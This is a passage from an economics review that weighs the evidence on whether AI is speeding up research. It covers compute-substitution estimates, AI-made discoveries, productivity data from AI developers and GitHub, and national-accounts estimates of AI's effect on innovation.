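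In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages double relative to the price of computing and a company responds by doubling its computing power per employee, σ is 1. If the company responds by more than that, σ is above 1, which means that computing can easily replace researchers.

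Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 by this method, so a company would use about six times as much computing per employee. But AI models have also grown, and researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on the number of such experiments a company could afford, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

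The two estimates have opposite implications. If σ is above one, software progress can accelerate without more chips whenever λ exceeds β, as when machines do all the research. If σ is below one, it can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced accelerating progress.

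Their data can't show which of the two estimates is right. They had no direct figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second estimate, they used training computing power to help explain research computing power, which they had calculated from the training figures. This leaves little for prices to explain and may be why the estimate is close to zero. The higher estimate is based on better data, but it leaves out the growth in model size, which clearly affects how much computing power an experiment needs.

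*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several possible bottlenecks. Developers need computing power to run automated researchers, carry out experiments and train new models, and a shortage for any of these uses could slow progress. So could a shortage of data, or of people for the tasks AI cannot yet do. More chips for automated researchers would therefore help only until experiments or training became the bottleneck.

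Even if a shortage of computing power kept AI progress from speeding up, progress could remain rapid if the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. But if each experiment has to grow along with the largest models, much of the new computing power will go into making experiments bigger rather than running more of them.

Other sciences need equipment, materials and test subjects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that thinking and these physical inputs combine with an elasticity of one, and gives thinking a weight of 70%, based on labour's share of research spending. A thousand times as much thinking then produces about 126 times as much research, even without more equipment. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it would produce only 3.3 times as much, and no amount of further thinking would noticeably raise that. Much of the disagreement about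 whether a century of progress could happen in a decade therefore depends on this elasticity, which researchers have barely measured outside AI. Laboratories can buy more equipment, but it takes time to build.

### How fast AI takes over the remaining tasks

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but object to the assumption that people will keep doing the limiting tasks for decades. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general work around 2030, whereas the main simulation implies the 2040s or later. Once machines do the limiting tasks, a low σ no longer ties growth to the slow improvement of people, although energy or raw materials could still hold it back.

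Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that they think will need people for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog's author thinks that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. The main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, which is little reason to expect it to run a kindergarten class or rewire a building. But the historical data are also a weak guide, since they end between 2017 and 2023 and barely cover the period in which AI became able to do many kinds of work.

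Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the January model. New ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whichever task is holding them back, because an invention is worth most there. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves tractors. Unlike GATE, it has no digital workers that a company could multiply by investing in them. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

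The computer-industry case is a partial answer to these objections, because it applies the fastest improvement in the historical data to the whole economy and the explosion still takes about 40 years. But firms in that case start by automating only about 4% of the remaining human tasks a year, and the critics expect AI to automate tasks much faster.

The critics' view is consistent with the finding by Davidson and colleagues that fast enough automation overcomes weak links, as the research example shows. If AI does its tasks perfectly and people move to the rest, research input grows each year by roughly the percentage of human tasks that AI takes over, divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3 and automation at 1.7% a year, research input grows by about 2.4% a year, less than the 3% needed to sustain TFP growth of 1% in the worked example.

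If the share of tasks left to people falls by 1.7% a year, it takes about 40 years to halve. If it halved every two years instead, research input would grow by 64% a year with the same σ. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is faster still, but it comes from tests of work done on computers. Medicine, energy and manufacturing also depend on laboratory work, clinical trials and construction, where progress on such tests is a much poorer guide to how soon machines will replace people.

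## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up research

No statistical agency measures m, the factor by which AI multiplies the world's research input. Researchers have instead counted discoveries, followed programmers and AI developers at work, and looked for signs of AI in productivity statistics. As of late 2026, AI can clearly do some frontier research, but how much it has added to the world's total research is less clear.

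### What AI has discovered

AI models have now made new discoveries. As recently as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, they had not made any, despite having memorised almost every known fact. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists three results from 2026 in which AI helped to settle all or part of a problem on a well-known list. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable, a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial formulas can be reversed by another one. Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro settled one of 100 open problems collected by the mathematician Ben Green. OpenAI's Astra model answered half of another problem on Green's list by constructing a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way.

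A theorem won't necessarily raise TFP, because firms may have no use for it. A counterexample shows that a claim is false, but it doesn't make anything cheaper to produce. Even a new algorithm may not help, because theorists often judge algorithms by how running time grows as problems become extremely large. An algorithm can be better by that measure and still be slower on every problem a company actually has. The methods behind these results may become useful, but perhaps only after a ten-year forecast has ended.

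Proofs also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, whereas testing a new battery design requires building the battery and wearing it out.

METR also compared public records of discoveries before and after January 2026. The sharpest rise was in discoveries of security flaws in software. Researchers reported 9 flaws in the data-transfer tool cURL in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption software OpenSSL, they reported 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. The most severe flaws have increased less, so these counts overstate the importance of the rise. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10%.

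Mathematics has probably sped up too, though METR found this hard to measure and considers the three solved problems weak evidence. Progress on algorithms shows no clear change in pace. The chess program Stockfish has improved at about the same rate since 2013, and its developers credit a language model for only one change. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, so some of the progress in AI itself may not be public. Researchers have also spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, so differences in spending may partly explain the difference between fields.

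The number of papers is an even weaker measure. On the preprint server arXiv, monthly submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. METR warns that such a count "clearly cannot be taken as an index of discoveries".

Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. AI may not explain the whole gap in output, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. If AI draws scientists towards the same questions, it also lowers λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated effort. Three times as much research would then bring much less than three times the progress.

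### Laboratory science and a disowned study

Evidence from laboratories is more relevant to medicine and industry, but there is less of it. Some of it concerns what scientists choose to work on. Bazzichi and colleagues describe research on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. Other studies they review find that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and at firms with enough expertise to reject its false leads.

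In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research in a paper that had seemed to settle whether AI speeds up research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, described the introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large US company. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company developed 17% more product prototypes.

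The institutional forecasts did not depend on this study. Hatzius and colleagues, Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel made their estimates before it appeared, and the later IMF and OECD estimates have no term for how fast laboratories discover materials. Literature reviews are more likely to have relied on the study, and any that report a 44% rise in new materials are repeating a figure that MIT has disavowed.

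The study had appeared to measure what a forecaster would need, from discovery through to new products in a single company. Without it, most of the detailed evidence comes from software.

### Code and progress at AI developers

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products, so any effect on research should appear there early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's products and tools as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

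Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research eight times as much code represents. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is one. Each researcher's output then rises by a factor of:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimated rise in research output hardly depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, because researchers would be producing eight times as much code in only 17% of their time. They would have spent the time saved on other work, and their output would have risen 2.75-fold. If σ is 2, AI would have made coding only about five times as fast, researchers would be spending 83% of their time on it, and their output would have risen 2.9-fold.

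The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain because there were few participants. Correcting for this at Anthropic would reduce the gain to about twofold. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa estimates about 2.5 times as much output per researcher and notes that others at METR disagree.

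Research at an AI company also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not provide. Kwa therefore uses a rule suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up in research = (gain in researchers' output)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same and researchers produce 2.8 times as much, the company's research moves about 1.8 times as fast. If they produce 2.5 times as much, it moves about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require researchers to produce 3.5 times as much. The exponents behind these figures are one person's estimate, but the adjustment explains how engineers could feel several times more productive while their company advanced less than twice as fast.

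Anthropic's own assessments changed during 2026. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In July, in the system card for its Claude Opus 5 model, it judged that the model did not cross the threshold. By early November it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

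The best outside evidence came the same week, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. The assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the increase to AI, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

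This is stronger evidence than a count of lines of code, because it concerns how fast the models improve. But outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR acknowledges that much of this removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. More computing power could also account for part of the doubling. The measure leaves out tasks without a clear specification, and human researchers probably matter most on those tasks.

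Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% (only two of 101 days) a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

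### Whether AI can choose what to research

Anthropic reports very large gains when people set the goal. Its staff regularly ask Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average result was about three times as fast as the original code in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

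AI agents have had more modest results on public problems that experts have worked on for years. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that AI agents have contributed little to this total, and that METR estimates people spent about 16 hours on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. METR (2026) warned in July that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve a highly optimised system.

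In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

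Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude what to do next without revealing what had happened. A second copy of Claude judged the answers. It rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The results show improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the test used only moments when they had chosen badly.

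In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic still placed the model well below its human researchers and engineers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. AI companies are therefore still some way from having AI do all their software research, as it does in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. Cotra notes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but the returns to software research are too uncertain to tell whether the acceleration will compound.

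### From code to finished software

Outside the AI companies, much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

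The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table shows their combined effect.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
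| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code about 8.4-fold on their own, close to the increase at Anthropic, but releases by only 20%. Releases do not measure research, so this does not disprove Kwa's estimate, but it suggests caution about any calculation that starts from the amount of code.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With so little substitution, the human stages strongly limit how much AI's extra output adds to finished work. People still have to review the code, decide what is worth finishing and publish it. More new apps are appearing in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor,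 or people may need more time to find them.

The comparison could be biased because developers choose when to adopt AI, and they may do so just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching developers on their earlier activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. They could not observe most of the software that companies build for their own use, and could judge quality only indirectly.

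The GitHub results also suggest that a company could easily misjudge its gains from AI. Developers ordered to double their output with AI might double their pull requests partly by splitting their work into smaller changes. Even without such splitting, twice as many pull requests could produce far less than twice as much finished software.

Randomised experiments avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to use AI, but the tools have improved faster than researchers can test them. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that AI autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. In early 2025 METR found that more capable tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

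In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, returning developers finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI and new recruits in about 4% less, though neither result rules out a slowdown. METR (2026) thinks the true gains could be much larger, because people who rely on AI have become reluctant to work without it, which kept some of the developers and tasks that benefit most out of the experiment.

The remaining evidence comes from surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, about their work in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI can save a lot of time on tasks that may not matter much, such as building a dashboard in an hour instead of a week.

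Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of the respondents regularly used Anthropic's coding tool. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Innovation in the national accounts

If AI were already making innovation much more productive, economists might be able to see it in national statistics. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* by dividing the economy into two sectors. The upstream sector produces commercial knowledge, such as software, designs and the results of company research. The downstream sector uses this knowledge, together with workers and machines, to make everything else.

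AI can raise labour productivity through two effects. The production effect is TFP growth in the upstream sector multiplied by that sector's share of the economy. The use effect is growth in knowledge capital per hour worked multiplied by that capital's share of income. To apply the method to recent US data, Bontadini and colleagues used software and software research as a stand-in for AI.

Labour productivity in US business outside farming grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. Software contributed 0.4 percentage points in the first period and 1.0 in the second, which is half of the growth in the second period and half of the increase between the two. A little over a third of the 1.0 points came from the production effect, as TFP in the software industries, which make up about 6% of business output, grew by 5.6% a year, up from 2.5%. The rest came from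 the use effect, as software capital per hour grew by nearly 10% a year. Bontadini and colleagues kept the main results in the version they published in May 2026.

But this measures software, most of which has little to do with AI. Most of the second period was over before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and businesses also bought a lot of ordinary software during that period. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that AI advances caused the acceleration.

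They also make a forecast. It depends on how much faster TFP grows in the upstream sector than elsewhere. That gap widened by 2.6 points a year between the two periods, and they attribute the change to generative AI and round it to 2.5. If the upstream sector makes up 15% of the economy and labour receives 60% of income, AI adds this much to annual productivity growth:

(0.15 × 2.5) + (0.15 ÷ 0.6 × 2.5) = 1.0 percentage points

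The estimate for Europe, where the upstream sector is smaller and has a weaker advantage, is 0.3 points. The US estimate is ten times CBO's adjustment for AI, though it is for labour productivity and CBO's adjustment is to TFP.

This method comes closer to the research channel than a task-based estimate, because better tools for making software lead to more software for everyone else. It still leaves out much of what growth theorists mean by research, since Bontadini and colleagues exclude changes to the process of science and the benefits that other firms get from an invention without paying for it. The gain could therefore be larger. On the other hand, they assume that the upstream sector can keep its advantage indefinitely, and research never gets harder in their model because it has no idea production function.

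### How far research input has risen

None of these studies measures m, but they help narrow it down. The table below applies the ten-year worked example to several possible gains. It assumes each gain arrives at the start of the decade and stays constant, and that the world has about 10 million researchers.

| Assumption | Rise in research input | TFP gain, no lag | TFP gain, eight-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
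| 10,000 researchers at AI companies produce 2.5 times as much | 0.15% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |
| A quarter of all researchers produce 40% more | 10% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| All researchers produce 40% more, but a lack of equipment absorbs part of the gain | 20% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| All researchers produce twice as much | 100% | 8% | 2% |

The figure in the first row is too low, because AI is also helping people outside the AI companies. But it shows why even a large speed-up at Anthropic has almost no direct effect on the world's research. Any larger effect would have to come through better AI that other researchers use.

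The last row is too high for 2026, because it would require every researcher in the world to match the upper end of what METR's respondents claimed, with no delays from experiments or equipment. The third row uses the lower end of those claims and the exponent of 0.55 from AI research. It is still generous, because many scientists use AI less than METR's respondents do.

Bontadini and colleagues calculate that software accounted for 45% of US business spending on research and development in 2022. If AI raised the useful output of that work by 30%, matching the increase in releases on GitHub, effective US business research would rise by about 13%. The worldwide rise would probably be smaller, since software makes up less of the research at universities and European companies.

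A rise of about 10% in the world's effective research by late 2026 therefore seems plausible, and 20% seems high. If λ is 1 and TFP was already growing by 1% a year, a 10% rise lifts TFP growth to 1.1% once the discoveries reach the economy. That increase of 0.1 percentage points is as large as CBO's whole adjustment for AI, but it is too small to detect in annual productivity figures.

AI's contribution to research could rise quickly. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as usual in March 2025 and twice as valuable as usual in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If AI's contribution to world research went from almost nothing to 10% in about three years, it added roughly 3% a year to research input, as much as all other sources of growth in the worked example combined.
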